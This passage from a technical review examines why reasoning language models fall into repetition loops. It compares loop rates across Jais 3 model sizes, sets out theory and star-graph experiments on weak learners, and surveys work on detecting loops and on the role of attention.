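These figures leave out the correct answers, so they are not loop rates. If loops were measured as a share of all responses, the difference between sizes would be larger, because small models also make more mistakes. For example, after training on the shorter traces, the 1.5B model solved 43% of the problems and the 32B model solved 87%.

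More training improved small models in Pythia, but it does not always help. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that small models often became much less accurate after training on 8,000 to 16,000 long reasoning examples, and attributes the decline to longer outputs, in which errors accumulate. This finding is about accuracy, not loops, but longer outputs also give a model more chances to start looping.

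### Six sizes of Jais 3

*Jais 3* (2026) has the widest same-family comparison of reasoning models. This technical report, published in November, covers six models for Arabic and English with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The developers started from the open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) and put all six through the same training stages. Continual pretraining on more text, much of it Arabic, ended with a short phase called the cooldown. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning, where they learned to reproduce example responses, about half of which included a reasoning trace.

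After each stage, the developers tested the models on 3,061 prompts, mostly mathematics, programming and general conversation, with reasoning on. Every model answered each prompt once at temperatures 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and could write up to 22,000 tokens. These are the loop rates according to Liquid AI's detector, averaged over the three temperatures:

| Model | Parameters used per token | After continual pretraining | After cooldown | After supervised fine-tuning |
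|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9B | 30.0% | 16.5% | 31.1% |
| 3.7B | 3.8B | 10.3% | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| 7B | 6.9B | 9.4% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| 32B | 32.2B | 2.9% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| 36B | 4.7B | 2.5% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 375B | 23.6B | 3.3% | 3.9% | 5.4% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the loop rate falls with every increase in size except the step from 32B to 36B. This agrees with what Pipis and colleagues found within model families on AIME problems. The benefit shrinks among the largest models, with the 375B model's loop rate only about one percentage point below the 32B model's. At earlier training stages, the loop rate follows size less regularly, but the three smallest models always loop more than the three largest.

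The exception at 36B may arise because that model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The 32B model uses all of its parameters for every token. K2-Horizon's developers trained both models on the same data, and neither went through reinforcement learning before the Jais 3 training began. They have about the same total size, but the 36B model uses only a seventh as many parameters per token and loops about one and a half times as often after fine-tuning. It still loops less than the 3.7B and 7B models, which use a similar number per token, so both the total and the number in use may matter. The comparison is imperfect because the 36B model also has a different attention mechanism (the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens) and its developers fine-tuned it at a higher learning rate.

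### How far the Jais 3 comparison isolates size

The 0.9B model differs from the others in more than size. It has its own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, with a vocabulary about a quarter as large. Its original pretraining used about 5 trillion tokens, compared with 22 trillion for the four middle models and 15 trillion for the 375B model. Ivgi and colleagues' checkpoints suggest that shorter training could by itself make a model repeat more, so the 31.1% can't be attributed to small size alone. A smaller problem is that the 3.7B model was fine-tuned on an earlier version of the examples.

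All six models had also completed K2-Horizon's post-training, the later training that prepares a model for use, but it differed by size. The small models were prone to loops, so the developers gave only the 3.7B and 7B models a short round of training against them. If that training still had an effect, it lowered the two models' loop rates and made the gap between 7B and 32B look smaller than it is. But little of the effect seems to have lasted, since both models looped in about 10% of responses after continual pretraining. The 3.7B and 7B models had also gone through reinforcement learning, unlike the 32B and 36B models. *K2-Horizon* attributes loops in small models to extensive training on long tasks, so the reinforcement learning could have widened the gap.

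The developers' measurements may favour large models because their detector finds only exact repetition and would miss the kind of endless rewording that Lazaridis and colleagues saw in the larger Gemma models. Differences in response length could also distort the comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three measures of looping that all depended heavily on length. A fine-tuned model appeared to loop 29 times less than its base model on one of them, but output length accounted for the whole difference. A fair comparison of model sizes would need to control for length, which is difficult because loops themselves make responses longer.

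False alarms probably explain little of the difference between sizes, because after later training against loops, the same detector flagged fewer than 2% of responses from every Jais 3 model as looping on the same prompts. The rates in the table are higher than users would see, because the developers chose low temperatures as a stress test. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7B model looped in 18.8% of responses at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. The recommended temperatures are 0.7 for Arabic and 1.0 for English.

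With these reservations, the comparison between 7B and 32B is the best evidence in the table that size affects how often a model loops. Both models use all their parameters and learned from the same 22 trillion tokens with the same tokenizer. After supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, the 32B model looped less than half as often as the 7B model.

Training also changed the loop rate substantially in models of a fixed size. Supervised fine-tuning raised it in all six models and nearly doubled it in the 0.9B model. In Ivgi and colleagues' study, however, instruction tuning reduced repetition, perhaps because their models learned from ordinary instructions and dialogue without long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning can also reduce other kinds of loop. When the original K2-Horizon 375B model operated a computer terminal, 12.9% of its runs at one stage contained at least five consecutive turns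 with a command to interrupt or close something. Reinforcement learning did not make these loops rarer, but they disappeared during supervised fine-tuning.

The finished Jais 3 models also show that a larger model does not necessarily replace loops with invented answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, the 0.9B model declined to answer 80% of the English questions it did not get right, and the 375B model declined 94%. K2-Horizon's training data includes examples of declining to answer, so the shift from repetition to invention that Ivgi and colleagues observed may depend on training. The test does not measure what the models do when they get stuck halfway through a long problem.

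The small models also learned the fine-tuning examples less accurately. Training loss measures this and is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the text it is learning. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the loss was 0.71 for the 3.7B model, 0.64 for 7B, 0.58 for 32B and 0.53 for 375B, and loops became rarer in the same order. (The 0.9B model's loss is not comparable because its tokenizer divides the text differently.) But the 36B model looped more than the 32B model despite having the same loss, so average loss cannot fully explain how often models loop.

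## Why a weaker learner should loop more: theory and small-scale experiments

The smaller Jais 3 models learned their training examples less accurately and looped more, but inaccurate learning could in principle cause any kind of mistake. Pipis and colleagues offer a theory of why it should cause repetition. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops far more often than its teacher, QwQ-32B, so its probabilities must differ in some way that favours loops. The researchers call such differences errors in learning. They describe two ways these errors cause loops, and they tested both on small networks trained from scratch to find paths through a simple graph.

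### Hard steps and easy steps

At many points in a trace, a model can take either a progress-making action, such as writing the next step of a proof, or a cyclic action, such as restating a fact or starting again. The right next step differs from problem to problem, so a model has to understand the problem to find it. Restating a fact works in much the same way everywhere and is easy to learn.

Proposition 3.1 in the paper describes an extreme case. Suppose there are n types of problem, all equally common, and each type has its own correct hard step, a₁ to aₙ. In a problem of type i, the training data take the step aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy cyclic step, a₀, with probability p. The learner cannot tell the types apart, so it must use a single set of probabilities, q₀ to qₙ, for all of them. Training minimises the average loss, which is

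$$\ell = -p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must also add up to 1. This is a convex problem, and at its minimum the ratios p/q₀ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) all equal the same constant. Since p and the n terms (1 − p)/n already add up to 1, that constant is 1, and the solution is

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

The cyclic step keeps its full probability because it is equally common in every type of problem, while the learner divides the probability of making progress among n candidates, only one of which is right. These are the best probabilities available to a learner that cannot tell the problems apart, so the training is not at fault. Pipis and colleagues call the effect risk aversion, although the learner is only matching frequencies.

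When the cyclic step has probability p = 0.3, a learner that recognises each problem gives the right step a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding always makes progress. If the learner confuses two steps, each gets 0.35, which is still more than 0.3. If it confuses three, each gets about 0.23, and greedy decoding takes the cyclic step instead. If that step leads back to the same point with the same probabilities, the model repeats it forever.

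The threshold depends heavily on how common cyclic steps are in the training data. At p = 0.01, the learner would have to confuse 100 steps before greedy decoding went wrong. The researchers suggest this is one reason many instruction-tuned models loop less than reasoning models, whose training traces contain far more restating and backtracking.

With n = 5, each hard step gets 0.14. Temperature then changes the chance of taking the cyclic step as follows:

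| Temperature | Chance of the cyclic step | Average number of cyclic steps before a hard one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | no escape |

Raising the temperature gets the model out of the loop, but it doesn't help the model identify which of the five steps is right. At any temperature above 0, when the model does move on, it picks the right step only a fifth of the time.

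### Loops in a star graph

To test this, Pipis and colleagues needed a task in which one step is hard to learn and the others are easy. They adapted one from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). A star graph has a root with several branches, each a chain of nodes that ends in a leaf. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's connections, the root, and one leaf as the goal, and has to write out the path from the root to that leaf. The path is simple to find by starting at the goal and tracing the branch backwards. Yet the models that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on 200,000 examples, including Transformers (the standard design for language models), chose a branch at random, so their accuracy with d branches stayed at about 1/d.

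The failure comes from next-token training, in which the model sees the correct path up to each point. Every node after the root has only one onward connection, so the model can predict the next node by looking up the previous one in the list of connections, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned to look up connections, only the first node after the root is left to learn. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) argues that this one token is then the only training signal for learning to trace a whole branch. A tracing procedure with one faulty step does no better than a guess, so training has no partial success to build on.

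Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning to find the right branch is at least as hard as learning parity. Parity is whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and it is notoriously hard to learn with the gradient-based methods that train neural networks. Although a Transformer can represent the solution, as they also note, training does not find it.

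To make the task resemble reasoning with backtracking, Pipis and colleagues added a separate start node before the root and trained on random walks instead of direct paths. At each node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump, which is the cyclic action, is easy to learn, and so is every forward move except the one at the root. The proposition predicts that a model that cannot distinguish the correct branch from the other four will assign probability 0.14 to each branch and 0.3 to the jump, as in the example above.

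The main network was a 12-layer Transformer with about 85 million parameters, trained on 2 million walks. In October 2026 the researchers published corrected results for all their graph experiments, after Taehyun Kim pointed out a mistake in the training code. The code had not excluded from training the filler tokens used to bring short sequences up to a common length. The researchers retrained the affected networks, and their main conclusions stayed the same, but earlier versions and summaries of the paper contain outdated figures. The tests of released models did not use this code.

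On graphs with five branches of four nodes each, the network looped much as the theory predicts. Under greedy decoding it often went back and forth between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. At higher temperatures the loops became much shorter, but accuracy rose only to about 20%. The training walks never enter a wrong branch, so the network had learned to return to the same branch after every jump, even when that branch was wrong.

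The network did not behave exactly like the learner in the proposition, which has no memory of earlier visits and would never leave the root under greedy decoding. Some of the network's greedy walks eventually left. At temperature 0.2, it jumped back from the root 6.16 times per test on average, compared with about 9 in the simple calculation. One reason may be that its probability of jumping back tended to fall over repeated visits.

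In a second version, the training walks also explore. From the root, they take the right branch with probability 0.5, one of the four wrong branches with a total probability of 0.2, and the jump back with probability 0.3. A walk that reaches a wrong leaf starts again. A network trained on these walks can recover from a wrong choice. Its greedy accuracy was close to zero, but at temperature 1 it reached the goal in 72.25% of tests, and its outputs averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.74 times the 24.6 that a perfect learner would need. The researchers therefore call temperature a stopgap that shortens the loops but leaves the network with the wrong probabilities. They see a similar pattern in released models. At temperatures where loops have largely disappeared, the OpenThinker3 students still write longer responses than QwQ-32B. A weaker model may also write more because it makes more mistakes that need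 correcting, so length alone is not strong evidence for this mechanism.

When the branches had two nodes instead of four, the same kind of network learned to choose the right branch with nearly perfect accuracy. Greedy decoding produced no loops without exploration and almost none with it. The root still had five branches, so n in the proposition must be the number of steps the learner fails to tell apart, not the number available. This makes the theory hard to test on real language models, because nobody has yet measured their n separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

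### Errors that persist from one visit to the next

The second mechanism does not require a hard step. Pipis and colleagues trained the same type of network on walks that follow one of the five branches, chosen at random, to its leaf and return to the root if the leaf is not the goal. The learner has nothing to work out at the root, because every branch has the same probability, 0.2, in the training data. A learner that searches this way should need five attempts on average to find the goal.

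A trained network's probabilities are never exactly equal. The branch this network visited most had an average probability of about 0.21, and under greedy decoding even that small an excess over the other branches decides which one comes next. These errors persisted across visits. On consecutive visits to the root, the network's top choice stayed the same 80.46% of the time. If the errors had been random from one visit to the next, the network would have favoured a different branch each time and soon reached the goal. Greedy accuracy was only 44.43%, and the most visited branch in each test received 11.84 visits on average.

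The researchers conclude that much of the network's preference comes from the probabilities it has learned, and exists before the network has made a choice it could repeat. Copying its own earlier choice could explain why the top choice persists, but the second choice also stayed the same on 60.29% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second choice.

Because these errors are small, raising the temperature works well against them. Accuracy rose to about 99% at the positive temperatures tested, and at temperature 1 the average output was 29.56 tokens long, almost the same as the training walks' average of 29.92. When a hard step causes the loops, outputs are still far too long at higher temperatures.

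Changing the training data removed these loops. In the new walks, any branch already visited loses 0.1 of its probability, which the unvisited branches share equally. After one failed attempt, for example, the visited branch has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four has 0.225. That difference is much larger than the network's errors. Under greedy decoding, the network trained on these walks never visited a branch twice and found the goal every time. So this kind of loop comes from what the network learned from its data, and a small network can avoid it without random decoding.

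The two mechanisms can also combine. In another experiment, the root has ten branches. The training walks take the right branch with probability 0.5 and four of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. Suppose a network initially cannot distinguish the branches and tries one that turns out to be wrong. It can now identify that branch as one that the walks visit, and the best probability it can assign to it is 0.125. It still cannot distinguish the other nine, so they share the remaining 0.875 equally and get about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the branch that has just failed.

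The trained network looped heavily on this task. The most visited branch received 16.89 visits on average, and accuracy was 15.0% with greedy decoding and 79.8% at temperature 1. Pipis and colleagues present the calculation only as a possible explanation. If it is right, a learner can return to a known mistake even when its training data favour the correct step over any single wrong step by four to one.

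### Where model size comes in

This explanation does not depend on the number of parameters, and the main network looped even though it was large enough to represent the solution. Size matters only if more steps are hard for a smaller model to tell apart. Pipis and colleagues consider this a plausible reason why smaller models in a family loop more, and they tested it in another experiment.

They used the graphs with short branches, since the 12-layer network had shown that training can find the solution there. They made the task somewhat harder by drawing the node labels from 50 numbers instead of 30, and trained networks with 1, 2 and 12 layers in the same way. The second column below counts jumps from the root back to the start, averaged over greedy outputs. The last two columns give the average probability of jumping back when the network is at the root, which is 0.3 in the training walks.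 One average pools all visits, and the other gives every output the same weight:

| Network | Jumps back per greedy output | Accuracy | Jump probability, all visits | Jump probability, outputs weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 7.1M parameters | 52.96 | 5.55% greedy, 15.2% at temperature 1 | 0.745 | 0.532 |
| 2 layers, 14.2M | 10.35 | 27.6% to 35.3%, depending on temperature | 0.472 | 0.356 |
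| 12 layers, 85M | 0 | nearly perfect | 0.286 | 0.286 |

This comparison is better controlled than any between released models, because all three networks had the same data, training settings and task. Making the network smaller was enough to cause severe loops on a task that had produced none.

However, the last two columns do not match the proposition. It predicts that a weak learner keeps the probability of the cyclic step at 0.3 and loses only the ability to choose among the hard steps, but the small networks also overestimated the cyclic step. The one-layer network gave it more than half of the probability on either average, so greedy decoding would usually have jumped back even if all the rest had gone to the right branch. In the two-layer network, confusing two branches would be enough to cause a loop, whereas the proposition requires three. The small networks therefore loop partly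 for a reason that the proposition does not include. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the cyclic step is both common and simple, and that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

The same overestimation appears early in training. After 1,000 of 100,000 training steps on the graphs with long branches, the 12-layer network gave the jump an average probability of 0.372 without exploration and 0.430 with it. An undertrained large network resembles a small one in this respect, which fits Ivgi and colleagues' results for early Pythia checkpoints.

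The evidence from these three networks is limited. They differ only in depth, and tracing a branch back from its leaf takes several lookups in a row, so a one-layer network may have too few stages to do this however many parameters it has. The one-layer network also often named connections that do not exist, which is a more basic failure than choosing the wrong branch. Chance can also affect the outcome of training on such graphs. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained each version of the original path-finding task 11 times from different random starting points, and in some versions only a few runs succeeded. Pipis and colleagues report one network of each size. The gap between 0 and 53 jumps is probably too wide to be due to chance, but the exact figures could change a good deal with another run.

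The theory may also help explain why the 36B Jais 3 model looped more than the 32B model at the same training loss. Training loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a trace are easy to predict. Two models could therefore have the same loss even if one does worse at the few points where it must choose between moving on and going back. Nobody has checked whether this happened in Jais 3.

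### From graphs to language models

In the graph, every action is a single token, and the researchers know its correct probability. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that in natural language the same reasoning step can be worded in many ways, so it is hard to sort possible continuations into distinct actions and estimate their probabilities. Several causes may also act at once in a real trace. The researchers found traces that resemble both mechanisms, but the resemblance does not establish the cause, and they call for a tighter link between the graphs and real models.

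To apply the proposition to language, they treat an action as a short run of tokens. Training to predict each token also trains the model to predict the whole run, so a hard step should still lose probability to its alternatives. But greedy decoding compares single tokens, which can change the result. Suppose five possible proof steps all begin with "So" and the cyclic step begins with "Wait". The five steps together still have a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding writes "So" and then chooses among them. The model would probably write a wrong step and carry on, much as the larger models in Ivgi and colleagues' study replaced repeats with invented answers. It would loop only if the wrong step later led it back to an earlier step. The proposition predicts a loop most directly when the hard steps differ at the first token, and it is unknown how often they do in real traces.

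The star graph is also an unusually difficult case. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls it a "minimal textbook adversarial example to next-token learning". Several changes make the original path-finding task learnable. When Frydenlund kept each branch's connections together and put the question before the graph, his model succeeded in all 11 runs with two, three, four or five branches. Moving the question made no difference when the connections were shuffled. Hu and colleagues solved graphs with five long branches using a network that also learns to predict backwards. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a small Transformer did so after learning to predict the order of upcoming tokens.

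Nagarajan describes further limits in an *FAQ* about the original paper. The complete failure occurs only when branches never divide, whereas language constantly offers several ways to continue. Nagarajan expects a model to solve the task if its training data mix graphs of different sizes, and agrees that reinforcement learning or a written chain of thought could help.

These results make it doubtful that ordinary training text contains many steps as hard as the first one in a star graph. They weaken the theory of loops less, because it only requires that some steps be harder to learn than going back. The capacity experiment does not depend on such extreme difficulty either, because the 12-layer network solved the graphs used there.

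Reinforcement learning has no teacher whose traces the model might learn badly, but Pipis and colleagues argue that it is roughly like training a model on the best of several of its own attempts. Those attempts are better than the model's usual ones, so a gap between the data and the learner remains, and hard steps could still cause loops. Pipis and colleagues did not test this experimentally.

The theory accounts for three of the surveys' main findings: most models loop more on hard problems, students loop more than their teacher, and training on traces full of backtracking raises the loop rate. It does not explain the Phi-4 loops that begin after the model has given its answer, when no hard step remains. It also does not predict that the larger Gemma 4 models would fail to finish lists that the smaller ones completed. Perhaps only the larger models had learned to recheck their entries,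 which would give them a cyclic step to fall back on, but this kind of explanation can fit almost any result after the fact.

### Other theories of repetition

An older theory attributes repetition to language itself. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, started from a simplified model in which each word depends only on the one before it. They measured its tendency to repeat by a quantity they call the average repetition probability:

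$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\frac{B^{2k}}{(\zeta n)^k}\right)$$

Here B is a table of the probabilities that one word follows another, n is the vocabulary size, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, sums each word's probability of leading back to itself after 2k steps, long enough for a passage of k words to occur twice. Fu and colleagues derived upper limits on R, one of which rises when many words lead to the same next word with high probability. They call this the high inflow problem. Text that keeps returning to such a word has many chances to repeat what followed it last time.

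To reduce repetition, they merged common pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary items. In a language model trained on Wikipedia text, this lowered one repetition score, the share of tokens that had already occurred shortly before, from 0.254 with ordinary temperature sampling to 0.180. Merging may lower this score simply by removing common words like "in" from the count. Human raters saw little difference, giving an average repetition rating of 3.40 for the merged vocabulary and 3.38 for nucleus sampling without it.

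This theory has no term for model size. The statistics of language are the same for every model trained on the same text, so they cannot explain why the 32B Jais 3 model loops less than the 7B model. They may explain why repetition is always an easy continuation, which Pipis and colleagues assume in their theory.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives a more general argument. A model's context window holds a limited number of tokens, so only finitely many sequences can fill it. Under greedy decoding, each sequence fully determines the next, so a model that keeps writing must eventually return to an earlier sequence and then repeat itself forever. The argument holds for models of any size, but it has little bearing on the loops in the surveys. As long as the whole response fits in the context window, the text there grows with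 every token and never returns to an earlier state. The theorem also puts no useful limit on the length of the cycle, which could be far longer than any response.

Another theory places the fault in how a model handles its own mistakes. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* analyzes a model that attempts a solution, identifies a step as wrong, and becomes less likely to take that step again. If the model can reliably find the earliest wrong step, the number of attempts it needs grows only moderately with the length of the solution. If it notices errors only in the second half, its chance of getting the first step right does not improve until it has made a very large number of attempts, about a million for a 40-step solution. These results assume the model never resumes from a point it has already rejected, and the paper treats reasoning loops as violations of that assumption.

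This theory does not include model size either, but the measurements differ by size. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B kept resuming from a rejected point in 44% of its failed AIME traces with greedy decoding and 28% with nucleus sampling, continuing the decline from the 1.5B to the 7B model. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at avoiding points they have already rejected. This resembles the second mechanism of Pipis and colleagues, whose network stopped looping once its training walks favoured untried branches.

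Other work mainly concerns what happens after the first repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) attributes repeated sentences to a shortcut in which the model copies whatever followed the same words earlier, and reports that a single earlier occurrence of a sentence usually makes it more likely to recur. Duan and colleagues think that a loop usually begins when the reasoning reaches an impasse, and that a particular pattern of attention then sustains it. Pipis and colleagues regard the growth of confidence during a loop as a catalyst. They could reproduce this growth by making 0.1% of the training walks endless loops. An impasse could well be a point where the next step is hard to learn, so the other accounts do not necessarily conflict with that of Pipis and colleagues. Copying may explain why a loop is hard to leave, but not why a small model enters one more often.

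## What happens inside a model during a loop

Starting a loop and staying in one may have different causes. A process that keeps models of every size in loops would not explain why small models start more of them. Researchers can record activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute for each token, but these recordings show only what accompanies a loop. To establish a cause, researchers have to change something, such as the text the model has just written or part of the network, and check whether the loop changes too.

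### How a loop begins

Duan and colleagues found a typical build-up to statement loops in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. During the semantic loop that comes first, more and more of the model's sentences open with "But" or "Wait". At such words the next-token probabilities are spread widely, so the trace could go in several directions. The researchers compared 50 looping responses with 50 others. These words were most frequent just before verbatim repetition began, and they also received an unusually large share of the attention there. (Attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, give each earlier token a weight. A word's share is its part of the total weight.)

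Duan and colleagues conclude that this concentration of attention drives the model into the loop, but their evidence is correlational. A model that cannot solve a problem will probably write "But" and "Wait" more often whatever causes the loop, and frequent words receive more attention in total. Numerical loops seem to begin differently. A task such as calculating a square root to many decimal places produces recurring digits, which soon fill the recent text.

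Pipis and colleagues came closer to an intervention by changing the model while keeping the text fixed. They cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's trace on Problem I-7 just before its final loop, then had that model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained an idea that would advance the solution. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 for the teacher and 8 for the student.

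They did the same with the trace in which the student kept reaching the same contradiction. From the first contradiction, the teacher, QwQ-32B, corrected the error in all 50 continuations at temperature 0.7, and the student in 19. Later in the trace, the student began repeating a few sums, such as 7 + 6 + 4 = 17. When the researchers cut the trace there, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations fell into the same loop, but at temperature 0.7 it made progress in 34 of 50 continuations, compared with 10 for the student.

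A model that rarely starts a loop can still continue one that another model started. The evidence comes from only two traces, and the two models differ in training as well as size. Still, it suggests that the larger model loops less partly because it avoids writing the confused text that leads to a loop.

### How early a loop can be predicted

Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell looping text from normal text by its activations. It was right more than 99% of the time in both models they examined, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. To get a warning before verbatim repetition starts, they applied the classifier to each new sentence and kept a running total of its scores:

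$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

Here x_i is the score of sentence i, and r is the average score in responses that do not loop. The total stays low while the text looks normal and climbs when many sentences in a row look like part of a loop. The system warns when the total remains above a threshold for several sentences.

Across eight reasoning models, this method detected 64% to 76% of statement loops in advance and raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. On average, the warning came about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before verbatim repetition. When the total did not have to stay high for several sentences, the method detected more loops, but the false alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

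Model size made little difference. In the R1-Distill-Qwen family, the detection rate was 74% at 7B, 76% at 14B and 72% at 32B, with false alarm rates of 24%, 28% and 30%. Similar signs therefore seem to precede loops in small and large models of this family.

The warnings would be less useful in practice than these rates suggest, because the researchers tested on about equal numbers of looping and normal responses. If a model looped in 100 of 1,000 responses, then at the 7B model's rates the system would correctly flag 74 loops and wrongly flag 216 normal responses, so about three quarters of its warnings would be false. The classifier is also probably detecting a semantic loop that has already begun, not predicting one while the reasoning is still sound.

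Prediction from the opening of a trace works much less well. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model did not finish its reasoning on 43.5% of them. Its accuracy was 96.5% when it finished and 11.5% when it did not.

The researchers then repeated the run, recorded activations at nine points between the 50th and the 300th token, and trained classifiers to predict which traces would never finish. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen unfinished trace above a randomly chosen finished one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Classifiers using activations scored between 0.56 and 0.62, while those using surface features such as repeated word pairs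 scored between 0.53 and 0.60. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). At the 150th token, the researchers tested all 28 layers, and the best AUC was 0.61.

Even this weak signal may reflect only how hard each problem is. AIME problems get harder towards the end of the exam. In the first run, the model failed to finish 41 of the 59 problems numbered 11 to 15, compared with 46 of the other 141. A predictor using only whether a problem was numbered 11 to 15 would have had an AUC of about 0.66, higher than the one using activations. Some unfinished traces may also not be loops, since the model could have been making slow progress. Oladri and colleagues tested a single model, so their results can't be used to compare models of different sizes.

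### How repetition reinforces itself

Repeating a passage makes the model more likely to repeat it again, an effect known as self-reinforcement. *Learning to Break the Loop* measured it in a 750-million-parameter model. The researchers put up to 100 copies of a sentence into the model's context and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. With one copy already in the context, over 90% of tokens had a higher probability than on their first appearance. The probabilities kept rising with more copies, then levelled off.

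Even the random strings became more probable as they were repeated. Sentences with a high initial probability rose faster and reached a higher ceiling, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences. Because the researchers inserted the copies themselves, the experiment shows that repeated text causes the rise in probability.

The same rise appears when reasoning models loop on their own. In both OpenThinker3-1.5B traces described above, the probability of the most likely next token climbed towards 1 once the final loop began. Duan and colleagues report that entropy, which measures how widely the next-token probabilities are spread, fell towards zero when a loop started. They also found that after many rounds of a loop, the activations for a repeated word, such as "But", were almost identical from one round to the next, so there was less and less to push the model towards a different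 continuation.

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia text used in *Learning to Break the Loop*, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. Pipis and colleagues showed that a model can learn to continue a repetition from very few examples. They returned to the star graph, where a network at the root either moves on or jumps back to the start, and replaced 0.1% of the training walks with walks that go back and forth endlessly between the start and the root. In the network trained on this mixture, the probability of jumping back began near the usual 0.3 and rose towards 1 as visits to the root accumulated. Without the added loops, it stayed roughly constant or drifted down.

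A short calculation shows why 0.1% can be enough. A round trip from the root to the start and back has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk and 1 in an added loop, so each round trip multiplies the odds that the current walk is an added loop by 1/0.21, or nearly five. Those odds are about 1 to 700 when a walk first reaches the root and about 17 to 1 after six round trips. At that point, the best possible prediction gives the next jump a probability of 0.96.

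Even a perfect learner would therefore assign a higher probability to the loop continuing as it repeats. Because accurate learning can produce this self-reinforcement, larger models are not obviously less prone to it.

The added loops also made the network perform worse. At temperature 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of jumps back from the root rose from 6.2 to 33.5, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%. In the task where all branches are equally likely, a similar effect appeared only when 1% of the training walks were loops. The average probability of the most visited branch then rose from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth. These experiments show that rare loops in training data can cause self-reinforcement. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the few heavily repetitive texts in pretraining data have the same effect on language models, but they did not test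 this.

### Attention during a loop

Duan and colleagues found that a looping model gives most of its attention to the first few tokens in its context and to the most recent ones, a pattern they call V-shaped. The pattern also occurs in normal text, where it does no harm. During a loop, however, the recent tokens are copies of the repeated passage, and their share of attention grows as the copies accumulate. The researchers believe this keeps the loop going, though they observed the pattern without altering it.

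Xu and colleagues explain why such a state could be stable. In the models they studied, the weight that an attention head gives to an earlier token depends on the content of that token and the current one, and on the distance between them. If the text repeats every 20 tokens, the head processes nearly the same content at the same distances as it did 20 tokens earlier. It therefore assigns nearly the same weights and passes on nearly the same information, and the model writes the same token again.

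Xu and colleagues also tried to stop loops by editing the cache, where a model stores what its attention heads need from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute it. When their monitor detected a loop, they deleted the repeated passage from the cache and kept the beginning of the prompt, a small sample of older text and some of the recent text. The loop rate of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 100% to 1.3% on their data-extraction prompts and from 93.5% to 2.7% on their story prompts. Llama3.2-1B improved by about as much. Pruning the cache continuously, rather than only when the monitor detected a loop, still left a loop rate of 79.8%.

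This is strong evidence that a loop depends on the model's access to the repeated text. It does not show that particular attention heads are responsible, because deleting text from the cache affects every head. Xu and colleagues also report that attention locks onto recent text more strongly in smaller models. Their main evidence is that small models collapse earlier and more often, which would also happen if small models started more loops.

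### The chance of escape

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, set aside how loops begin and calculated how long they last. Suppose the context already contains k copies of a passage of L tokens. Let q_{j,l} be the probability that, after j copies, the program picks the passage's l-th token again. The probability of at least m further copies is then

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies})=\prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1}Q_j,\qquad Q_j=\prod_{l=1}^{L}q_{j,l}$$

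Q_j is the probability of completing one more copy, so 1 − Q_j is the probability that the model leaves the loop during that copy. It can leave at any token. If a passage has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the model completes another copy with probability 0.82. If each token has a probability of 0.999, the model completes another copy with probability 0.98.

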